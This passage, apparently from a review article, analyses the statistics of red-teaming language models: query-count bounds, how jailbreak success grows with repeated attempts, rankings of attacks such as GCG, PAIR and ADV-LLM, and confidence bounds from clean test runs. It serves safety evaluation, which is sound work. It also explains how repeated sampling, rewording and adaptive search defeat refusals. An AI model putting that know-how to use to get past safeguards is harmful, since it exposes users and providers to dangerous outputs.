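The assumption about *N* × I_max has a smaller flaw. Kaneko and Baldwin define I_max by what a query can reveal at the start of the attack. In an adaptive attack, a question about a specific wording might reveal little at first but much more once earlier answers have identified the right topic. A safe version would define I_max as the most a query could reveal, whatever the attacker already knew. The two quantities are equal in the table's examples, so the flaw doesn't affect them.

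Greater accuracy can require more queries, but the formula measures its cost incorrectly. Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues, in *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, give a new proof of a 1976 result about sending one of *M* messages over a noisy channel when the sender can see what arrived. For small error probabilities, the average number of transmissions is at least about

$$\frac{\log M}{C}+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{C_1}.$$

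The first term is the number of transmissions needed to narrow down the message, and *C* is the most information that one transmission can carry. The second is the number needed to confirm the message, and *C*₁ measures how easily the receiver can tell apart the two most distinguishable signals. Kaneko and Baldwin divide log(1/ε) by information instead of distinguishability. Information about a yes-or-no property can't exceed one bit, but distinguishability has no upper limit. For answers that are right 90% of the time, distinguishability is 2.54 bits, nearly five times the information.

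If some answer rules out a possibility with certainty, *C*₁ is infinite and confirmation takes no extra queries. For example, if a chatbot evades a question half the time and otherwise answers it truthfully, a tester who keeps asking until it answers needs two queries on average and is never wrong. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) extends the result to an investigator who chooses each test in light of earlier results, as an adaptive red-teamer does. The minimum in that paper also depends on the number of possibilities and the allowed error.

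### When there are many possible values

Fano's inequality is more useful when the attacker is trying to recover something with many possible values, such as the exact text of a chatbot's hidden instructions. For *K* equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I(Z;T)}.$$

With a million possible values, one bit per answer and a 1% error, the minimum is 19 queries. Allowing a 10% error lowers the minimum only to 17. With two possible values, the numerator is −ε, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

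The paper then replaces the top of the fraction with log₂(1/ε) when *K* is large enough that log₂(1/ε) is the smaller of the two. For a 1% error, this is valid from about 210 values upwards. But it gives a much weaker bound in the million-value example, lowering the minimum from 19 queries to seven. The original claim can therefore hold for recovering a long hidden text, but the paper also applies it to jailbreak success, which has only two values.

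The version Kaneko and Baldwin presented at NeurIPS contains the same faulty step. For many-valued properties, it adds the condition that the answers must be independent and identically distributed once the hidden value is fixed. This condition suits a repeated query better than an attack whose questions keep changing.

### Inferring a property and finding a failure

Even a correct minimum number of queries for guessing a hidden property would not necessarily apply to jailbreaking. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes adversaries who try to infer forbidden information from those who try to force a particular output. Kaneko and Baldwin's framework treats both as inference. In their proof, an error is a wrong guess about the property, so a tester who correctly predicts that the target will refuse every query makes no error but hasn't found a jailbreak.

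Finding one failure can be much easier than finding them all. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate inputs cause a failure. A tester who tries them in random order needs about five queries on average to find one. Identifying all 200 would take more than 700 yes-or-no answers, even with the best possible questions. Finding a failure can also be harder than learning that one exists. A tester who is reliably told that exactly one of 1,000 inputs causes a failure may still need hundreds of tries to find it.

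Hwang and Seok (2026) show in *What Response Marginals Miss* that information per query, even when calculated correctly, may not predict how hard a search is. They studied backdoors, hidden flaws that make an image classifier give an attacker's chosen label whenever a certain trigger is present. The tester has a list of possible models but doesn't know which one is the target, and has to name a trigger that works on it.

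Two families of models were constructed to have exactly the same success rate for every combination of model and trigger. Any first query also carries the same amount of information in both families. In the fast family, well-chosen queries keep halving the main group of possible models. In the slow family, a query may eliminate only one model. The table gives the number of queries that guarantees success.

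| Possible models | Fast family, label visible | Slow family, label visible | Either family, hit or miss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

Hwang and Seok confirmed the first two rows with trained image classifiers, and the third follows from their formulas. They built the families to produce this gap, so its size can't be used to predict the difference for a language model. The gap does show that the information in a first answer cannot determine the query count by itself, because later answers may repeat what the tester already knows. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) notes that information gives a lower bound on the number of queries, but that very little else seems to be known about how the two are related.

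In the last column, with 24 possible models, a tester who records only hits and misses may need 23 queries, while one who also reads the wrong labels needs four or seven. Extra feedback can never raise the minimum number of queries, because the tester can ignore it. In red-teaming, a refusal that reveals which rule the target applied may help in a similar way, although nobody can list every possible language model in advance.

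### What the experiments found

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments are informative about access despite the error in the proof. They tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Each attack was meant to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak the model, or recover text that it had been trained to forget, and could use up to 2,000 queries.

The study compared four levels of disclosure to the attacker: the answer text alone, the text with token probabilities (how likely the model rated each piece of text), the text with visible reasoning, or all three. The adaptive attacks were GCG and PAIR, and the non-adaptive attack sent paraphrases of the original request.

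The researchers trained a small language model to relate what the attacker saw to whether the attack succeeded, and used it to estimate the information in each response. They plotted this estimate against the number of queries needed, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information halves the number of queries. The slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 for adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for paraphrasing.

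Kaneko and Baldwin say that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, although their table gives a *p*-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. One such value is unsurprising when several regressions are run for seven models. More importantly, any formula that divides a constant by the information per query, including the corrected one, has a slope of −1, so the slopes don't support the disputed log(1/ε) term.

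The information estimates are also hard to interpret for jailbreaks, because an automatic moderation service judged from the response whether a jailbreak had succeeded. If the response text determines that verdict, token probabilities and reasoning can't add information about it. A higher estimate may instead mean that the extra signals helped the small model predict success, or that the responses themselves had changed.

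Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries with answer text alone, about a hundred with token probabilities and a few dozen with visible reasoning. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' own institute, MBZUAI, gives these figures more loosely as thousands, hundreds and dozens. It also cautions that the information estimates are approximations and that real services can leak information in other ways, such as through response times.

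Some of the reduction occurred because GCG chooses text by its effect on token probabilities and, without access to them, had to estimate them by sampling the model's output. The effect of visible reasoning is less clear. GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models produced it in response to a prompt to think step by step, which may have changed their answers as well as revealing more to the attacker.

In these experiments, lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, also reduced the estimated information and increased the number of queries needed. *Spore* (2026), which studies the extraction of private data from AI agents, found no clear change in query counts across temperatures. It tested a different attack, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but the effect of temperature may not be general. *Spore* also adopts Kaneko and Baldwin's formula as a theoretical limit without re-examining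 the proof.

### What the tester can see

A company's own testers may be able to see token probabilities and reasoning that outside users cannot. If they find a jailbreak in 30 queries, an outsider using the same adaptive method might need several hundred. The failure still matters, because an outsider could find the successful input by luck or get it from someone else. The testers can check whether that input works for outside users by sending it through the public interface, which takes only a few more queries.

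The difference matters more when a test finds nothing. Thirty failed queries by a tester who sees only the answer text are weak evidence that an attacker who can also see the model's reasoning would fail too. The same 30 failures are more reassuring if the tester could also see the reasoning and the method made use of it. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, token probabilities made no difference to the paraphrasing attack because it ignored them. Before comparing query counts, a reader therefore needs to know what the tester could see and which of those signals influenced the next query.

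## Why success rates depend on the number of attempts

A tester who makes more attempts at each goal will report a higher success rate, even if the target, the attack and the judge stay the same. The size of the increase depends on how the success probability varies between goals.

### One goal

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

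$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% with 90 attempts, which was Chao and colleagues' limit per goal. The attack is no more likely to work on the ninetieth attempt than on the first. With twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 18%, so a few-query test would usually miss this failure.

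The formula applies when a tester repeatedly sends the same request to a model whose answers vary at random. It doesn't apply to an adaptive attack, whose chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for PAIR with one, two and three rounds of revision, averaged over three versions of the attacking model's instructions. Against Mistral-7B, the success rate was 20% after one round, 40% after two and 59% after three. Independent attempts with a 20% chance each would have reached only 36% after two and 49% after three, so revision probably made the later rounds more effective than the first. Results for Qwen3-0.6B were mixed. The success rate after two rounds was 57%, above the 53% expected from independent attempts, but after three it was 67%, slightly below the expected 68%.

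*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, states that success rates change differently with the number of attempts depending on whether those attempts are near-duplicates, independently sampled variations or adaptive attacks. A curve of success rate against attempts therefore depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model.

### Many goals

With a list of *n* goals, the expected ASR@k is the average of the formula over the list:

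$$\text{expected ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Three invented lists of goals each have an ASR@1 of 5%. On the even list, each attempt at any goal has a 5% chance of success. On the all-or-nothing list, every attempt succeeds for one goal in twenty and fails for the rest. On the mixed list, each attempt has a 41% chance of success for a tenth of the goals and a 1% chance for the rest.

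| Attempts per goal | Even list | All-or-nothing list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 67% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 5% | nearly 100% |

ASR@1 therefore does not determine ASR@k. If ASR@1 is 5%, ASR@20 for independent attempts could be anything from 5% to 64%. ASR@20 is highest when all goals are equally hard, because fewer attempts then go to goals the attack has already achieved. Putting the average success probability into the one-goal formula will overstate ASR@k whenever goals differ. Feng and colleagues note that a given attack may never achieve some goals, for example because a filter always blocks them, and ASR@k then levels off below 100%, at the share of goals the attack can achieve.

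A second attempt at every goal gives some information about the differences. The expected ASR@2 is twice ASR@1 minus the share of goals on which both attempts succeed, which is 9.8% for the even list, 5% for the all-or-nothing list and 8.3% for the mixed list. Two attempts per goal could reveal the all-or-nothing pattern fairly quickly, but distinguishing 9.8% from 8.3% would take well over a thousand goals.

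The differences between goals also affect how to divide a small number of attempts. If a tester picks one goal at random and tries it twenty times, the chance of finding a failure is 64%, 5% or 26%, depending on the list. If the tester picks a new goal at random for each attempt, the chance is 64% for all three lists, because each attempt has a 5% chance of success. Feng and colleagues derive separate formulas for these two situations. A tester who needs only one failure and doesn't know which goals are easy should spread the attempts across goals, unless each refusal helps improve the next attempt enough to make it worth staying with one goal.

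A tester who has made *n* attempts at each goal can calculate ASR@k for any *k* up to *n* without sending more queries. If *c* of the attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Feng and colleagues cite this formula from research on models that write code. With one success in ten attempts, it gives 50% for *k* = 5. Treating the observed 10% as the true probability and using the one-goal formula gives 41%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The tester must complete all *n* attempts to use the selection formula. A tester who stops at the first success can still count how many goals had been achieved by each attempt, but the curve varies more by chance.

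### Asking again without an attack

Models can fail even when someone repeats a request without disguising or rewriting it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They first took one *greedy* answer per request, for which the model always chose the most likely next piece of text. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

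| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged on their greedy answers. With repeated sampling, Llama initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. A test with only a few queries would end too early to show this reversal.

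The two columns differ in decoding settings as well as the number of answers, since one uses greedy decoding and the other uses sampling. A single sampled answer would have been a better baseline. Judge errors may also explain some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests in this test as failures even if the model never failed. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that errors were rarer than that, at least on its answers. The models are also fairly small, so the table doesn't show how much the rates of leading commercial models would rise.

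Nguyen and colleagues found a similar increase with far fewer samples. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older model, at the default temperature of the software they used. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, half the requests had at least one answer that their judge model classified as a success, though some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. Both results are consistent with each answer having a 0.7% chance of success, whatever the request. At that rate, a tester who sends each of the 50 requests once has about a 70% chance of seeing no successes.

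Rewording a request can raise the chance of a harmful answer much more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective rewording. A tester who could send only 25 queries would almost certainly find nothing by repeating the original, but would have at least a 28% chance of success by sending each rewording once.

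### When the weaker attack overtakes

Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that helps a harmful request get past a refusal, and with random changes to the letters of the request. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt per goal, but the random changes had the higher rate by the fifteenth attempt.

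The single-attempt figures below are averages of the distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted to the success probabilities of the 159 goals. They measured the other figures.

| Attack on GPT-4.1-mini | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | about 27% | 66.9% | 75.2% |
| Random letter changes | about 15% | 83.3% | 92.6% |

The fitted distributions also suggest why this happened. ADV-LLM had a better than even chance of success per attempt on about a quarter of the goals but a chance below 1% on nearly two-fifths of them, so it succeeded quickly on the easy goals and then made slow progress. Random changes had a better than even chance on only about 7% of goals, but they also had a chance below 1% on fewer goals, about a quarter. A tester would have recommended ADV-LLM as the stronger attack after five attempts per goal, but the random changes after fifty.

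The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. For an attack using random letter changes, the fitted success rate for a single attempt was about 5% against Llama-3.1-8B and 15% against GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama looked safer. After 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 97.6% for Llama and 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. This reversal is less certain than the one between attacks, because the two models' rates at 1,000 attempts were almost equal according to a second judge (88.0% and 88.6%).

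Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many responses each could collect. One attack repeatedly rephrased the request and could collect up to 25 responses per goal, while the other put the request inside a fictional story and received a single response. The rephrasing attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When both attacks could collect at most five responses, it was 50 points lower. The new limit also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the number of responses alone.

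### The best of 392 responses against one

The comparison between 89% and 31% that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated that one. The rival method, GCG, used 500 steps to improve a string of text added to the request. The judge then evaluated one response to the request with the final string.

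Let *s*ⱼ be the verdict on response *j* to a randomly chosen goal. If the scoring model picks well, the two figures estimate

$$\Pr[s_1=1]\quad\text{for GCG and}\quad\Pr\left[\max_{1\le j\le 392}s_j=1\right]\quad\text{for Generation Exploitation.}$$

The maximum is 1 if any of the responses succeeds. A goal with a 1% success probability per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. If every goal were equally hard, a probability of less than 0.6% per response would be enough for an overall score of 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate strings from its 500 steps.

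To test whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, they then sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting, plus two higher temperatures. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. That is below GCG's 31%, although the two figures come from different experiments. But the success rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

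Raising the temperature can increase the best-of-49 rate while leaving the single-response rate level, because it changes how success is distributed across goals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance. Suppose that at a low temperature 20% of goals always succeed and the rest never do. At a higher temperature, the easy goals succeed 84% of the time and the others 4% of the time. The single-response rate is 20% at both temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rises from 20% to 89%.

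Repeating a plain request can compete with elaborate attacks when one success among many responses is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 attack methods about 50 attempts each. They sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the earlier comparison, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. Chu and colleagues had also tested the unmodified requests, but with only one response each, and 31% had succeeded.

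These figures need some caution because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as a question about using adult dating apps, so 83% is not a good estimate of how often someone could get the model to do something dangerous. But both tests included the harmless requests, and anyone who claims that an attack works better than repeating a request should have to show it with the same requests and the same number of responses.

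### When one attempt is the right number

Most chatbot users don't send the same request a thousand times, so a high success rate after a thousand attempts may be a poor guide to their experience. For harm to users who aren't trying to cause any, such as someone who receives false medical advice, the right measure is the single-attempt rate, which should be measured on requests that resemble real use. The expected number of harmful answers is then the number of requests multiplied by the average success probability, however much that probability varies between goals.

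A success rate that is low for one user can still matter to the provider. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer would give one a day, on average, if it received a million requests daily. A test of 159 goals with twenty attempts at each would have only about a 0.3% chance of producing such an answer. The provider would be right to ask about the success rate of single attempts, but would need far more than a few queries to measure it.

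One attempt may also be the right number to assume for some deliberate attacks. An attacker might hide an instruction in a document that an AI agent will read only once, or a service might suspend an account after the first suspicious request. But if the attacker plants the instruction in 100 documents or opens 100 accounts, the right number is closer to 100.

Someone who wants a phishing website can usually keep asking until one answer works. For this threat, *k* should be the number of attempts the attacker can make before giving up or getting blocked. If a provider reliably blocks people after twenty attempts, ASR@20 is a reasonable measure of what one person can do with the tested attack. It may understate what a group can do if its members share what works. It may overstate what an attacker can do with answers they can't check, such as several sets of technical instructions when they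 can't tell which set is right.

Some attackers need an attack to work every time, for example to run an automated scam that depends on a model's cooperation. *The Great Pretender* (2026) analyses a measure that counts a goal only if all *k* attempts succeed. Its expected value is the average of *p*^*k*, so it falls as *k* increases. At twenty attempts, it is still 5% for the all-or-nothing list but almost zero for the even and mixed lists, so the list that looked safest against an attacker who needs one success is the most useful to one who needs reliability.

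## What a handful of successes or failures proves

One successful attack proves that a target can fail. If a chatbot builds a phishing page on the fourth of twenty attempts and a person confirms that the page would work, later refusals don't change that result. Twenty refusals prove much less, because a chatbot that helps once in a hundred attempts would usually refuse all twenty. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea, that finding a failure shows a system isn't robust but passing a targeted test doesn't show that it is.

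A single success gives little information about how often the target fails. One success in twenty independent attempts is compatible with a success probability as low as 0.26% or as high as 21.6% (each a one-sided 95% confidence limit).

### The bound from zero successes

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound *U* at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

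$$(1-U)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For twenty attempts, *U* is 13.9%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same formula for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method for estimating a probability from a count.

The *rule of three* approximates *U* as about 3/*n* when *U* is small. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *U*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *U*) is close to −*U* for small *U*.

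| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of missing a 1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% | 5% |

A bound below 1% therefore takes 299 attempts, and a bound below 0.1% takes 2,995. The lower limit is zero however many attempts fail, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a run with no successes cannot show whether success is rare or impossible.

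The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true success probability were above 13.9%, fewer than 5% of twenty-attempt tests would have no successes. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true figure is below 13.9%, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

### What the bound assumes

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and drawn at random from the distribution the tester cares about, the target doesn't change, and the judge recognises a success.

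Attempts that share a template are often not independent. If a tester writes five versions of each of four templates, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the test has only four independent attempts, and the bound rises from 13.9% to 52.7%. For weaker correlation, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction from survey sampling. It divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

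Sampling several responses to each prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. So readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

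The target can change during a test if the provider updates the model or if a chatbot remembers earlier attempts. Suppose all twenty attempts fail, but the provider updates the model after the tenth. Each version has then been tested only ten times, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 25.9% for each.

A run with no successful attacks on one kind of input also isn't evidence about another kind unless there is some reason to link them. Kaur compared the wording and meaning of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with those of 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. The bound also describes an average over the distribution, and individual goals may be much easier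 to achieve.

Adaptive search violates several of these assumptions. Each attempt depends on earlier responses, the chance of success changes along the way, and the tester chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred queries. After one failed campaign, the upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is 95%. After three failed campaigns, each started from scratch, it is 63%. These bounds don't apply to the success probability of a single attempt.

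Twenty failed adaptive attempts still support the weaker claim that, with 95% confidence, at least one attempt had less than a 13.9% chance of success. If every attempt had at least that chance, whatever had happened before it, all twenty would fail at most 5% of the time. The failures show that the search did not consistently choose effective inputs, but the target could still have a weakness that the search never reached.

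The tester can also report that this procedure found nothing with this budget. To cover ordinary use as well, the tester could set aside another twenty queries for a random sample of realistic requests. The usual bound applies to that sample, whatever happened in the adaptive search.

### How much a clean run should change a belief

A confidence bound doesn't say how far a result should change someone's mind. Kaur's paper, published in July 2026, addresses this with a *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the result if the target is risky, divided by its probability if the target is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the target is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. If a risky target fails at rate *p* and an acceptable one at half that rate, the ratio for *n* clean attempts is

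$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

For a rate of 1% and twenty attempts, the ratio is 0.90, so someone who was 50% confident that the target was risky should lower that only to 47%. After 520 clean attempts, the number of prompts in AdvBench, it would fall to about 7%.

Kaur uses this formula to calculate how many clean attempts different claims require. The table includes the confidence bound for comparison.

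| Effect of a clean run | Risky rate 1% | Risky rate 0.1% | Risky rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the target is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Would miss a target with this rate less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur argues from these numbers that safety benchmarks can give good evidence about common failures but not about very rare ones. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. For a test of twenty attempts, the same limit is about 6.6%.

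The paper then compares eight published test suites with these requirements. It uses only their sizes and assumed failure rates, so no models were tested. Seven of the eight are large enough to catch a 1% failure rate 95% of the time. At a 0.1% failure rate, a model would get through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a harmful output 59.4% of the time. Detecting an improvement is harder. In simulations of a drop from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a statistically significant difference ranged from 14.9% with XSTest's 250 prompts to 59.3% with SafetyBench's 2,100. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. These figures don't rank the suites by quality because, as Kaur acknowledges, the suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, tests whether models refuse safe requests.

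Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure when the risky rate is above 0.13%. The two results conflict only between 0.13% and about 0.27%. Above that range, a risky target would usually produce enough failures that seeing only one in 520 also points towards safety. At a rate of 1%, for example, both results favour the acceptable target, and the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure.

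For a test of twenty attempts, the crossover is at about 3.5%. At a rate of 1%, one success would raise the belief that the target is risky from 50% to 65%, while a clean run would lower it only to 47%. Kaur treats separately the question of whether a target can produce a harmful output at all. A reproduced success shows that it can, whatever the success rate.

Skilled attackers can make a clean result much more informative. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a risky target and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the target is risky by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). In Kaur's illustration, *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, so one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. At a risky rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much. If *q*₀ is 85% instead, a failed campaign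 divides the odds by only 1.5, because the attack succeeds almost as often against acceptable targets as against risky ones. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a method good at distinguishing the two.

Testers have to measure *q*₁, the chance that a campaign succeeds against a model with the weakness, on a reference model known to have it. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this figure. Measuring it also takes many campaigns, since even five successes out of five show with 95% confidence only that *q*₁ is at least 55%. If *q*₁ is 55%, a failed campaign would lower a tester's belief that the target has the weakness only from 50% to 31%, even if *q*₀, the chance of success against a model without the weakness, were zero. A failed campaign is even weaker evidence if the target behaves better than the reference model because it detects the test.

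### Stopping at the first success

A tester who only wants to prove that a failure exists can stop at the first successful attempt. Dividing one by the number of attempts then overestimates the success rate on average, because an early success ends the test before further unsuccessful attempts can lower the figure. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the tester allows up to twenty, the rate calculated this way averages about 25%.

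If testing stops at the first success and that comes on the third attempt, the naive rate is 33%, but the true probability could be as low as 1.7% or as high as 77.6%, with 95% confidence in each limit. The simplest way to avoid the bias from stopping at the first success is to decide the number of attempts in advance and complete them all. Another is to continue until the second success. If it comes on attempt *N*, the estimate 1/(*N* − 1) is correct on average, provided there is no cap on attempts.

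Stopping as soon as a test comes back clean can also make a target look safer than it is. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak, patches the model and repeats a twenty-attempt test until one run is clean. If the patches don't work and each attempt still has a 13.9% chance of success, a single run has a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance of getting at least one clean run rises to 14% over three runs. Someone who sees only the last run would have too much confidence in the model.

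### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Sequential tests let a tester check the results after every attempt and stop at any point without losing the error guarantee. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains them as bets against a hypothesis. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and places bets that don't make money on average if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so a tester who gets there can stop and reject the hypothesis.

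For example, suppose a tester wants to show that the success probability is below 15%, and bets that it is 2%. Each failed attempt multiplies the tester's money by 0.98/0.85, or 1.15, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.15, or 0.13. The tester reaches 20 units after 22 failed attempts, or after 37 attempts if one of them succeeds. A test with its length fixed in advance would need 19 attempts with no successes or 30 with one, so the test that can stop at any time needs 3 to 7 more queries in these cases.

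The same approach can produce a *confidence sequence*, a range for the success rate that is valid at every attempt simultaneously. A tester who stops at the first success can report that range instead of the naive rate, which is biased. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) applies this idea to the chance that the next output tested will contain a type of failure not yet seen.

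Zhou and colleagues adapted sequential tests to adaptive search. They test the hypothesis that the system meets a minimum standard on every group of inputs above a certain size (5% of all inputs in their experiments). The tester chooses a group that looks weak, draws an input from it at random, and updates the bet. Suppose the standard allows a 5% failure rate and the tester bets on 30%. Each failure of the system multiplies the money by six, and each pass multiplies it by 0.74. Three failures in ten draws turn one unit into about 25, so the tester can conclude that at least one group fails more than 5% of the time. The conclusion is valid even if the tester chose every group using earlier results. An attack written by hand can prove that a failure exists, but it can't be used in this test because it isn't a random draw from a large group.

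Zhou and colleagues also prove that an adaptive test can't reliably pass a system early, because a search that has found nothing so far might still find a failure by using earlier results to choose later queries. If the allowed error rate is 5%, any valid procedure has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring, before the planned budget runs out, that the search will not find a failure. A tester can therefore stop early to report a failure, but has to use the whole budget to report a pass.

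How much a pass proves depends on how good the search was. In an experiment with artificially added errors on science questions, a search given the list of affected questions found the problem in 15 to 25 observations. Systems with the same problem often passed when the search followed a plan fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. The adaptive search sampled the less accurate categories more often, even though it was not given the categories.

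### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. A judge's *true positive rate* (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of real successes it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it flags by mistake. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

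If a judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless responses as successful attacks, a test of twenty harmless responses has a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. A tester who trusted the judge would therefore report a failure more often than not, even though every response was harmless.

Most of the responses a judge flags can be harmless even when the judge seems accurate. Suppose 1% of responses are real successes, and the judge flags 90% of those along with 5% of harmless responses. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 90 real successes and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. The measured success rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate.

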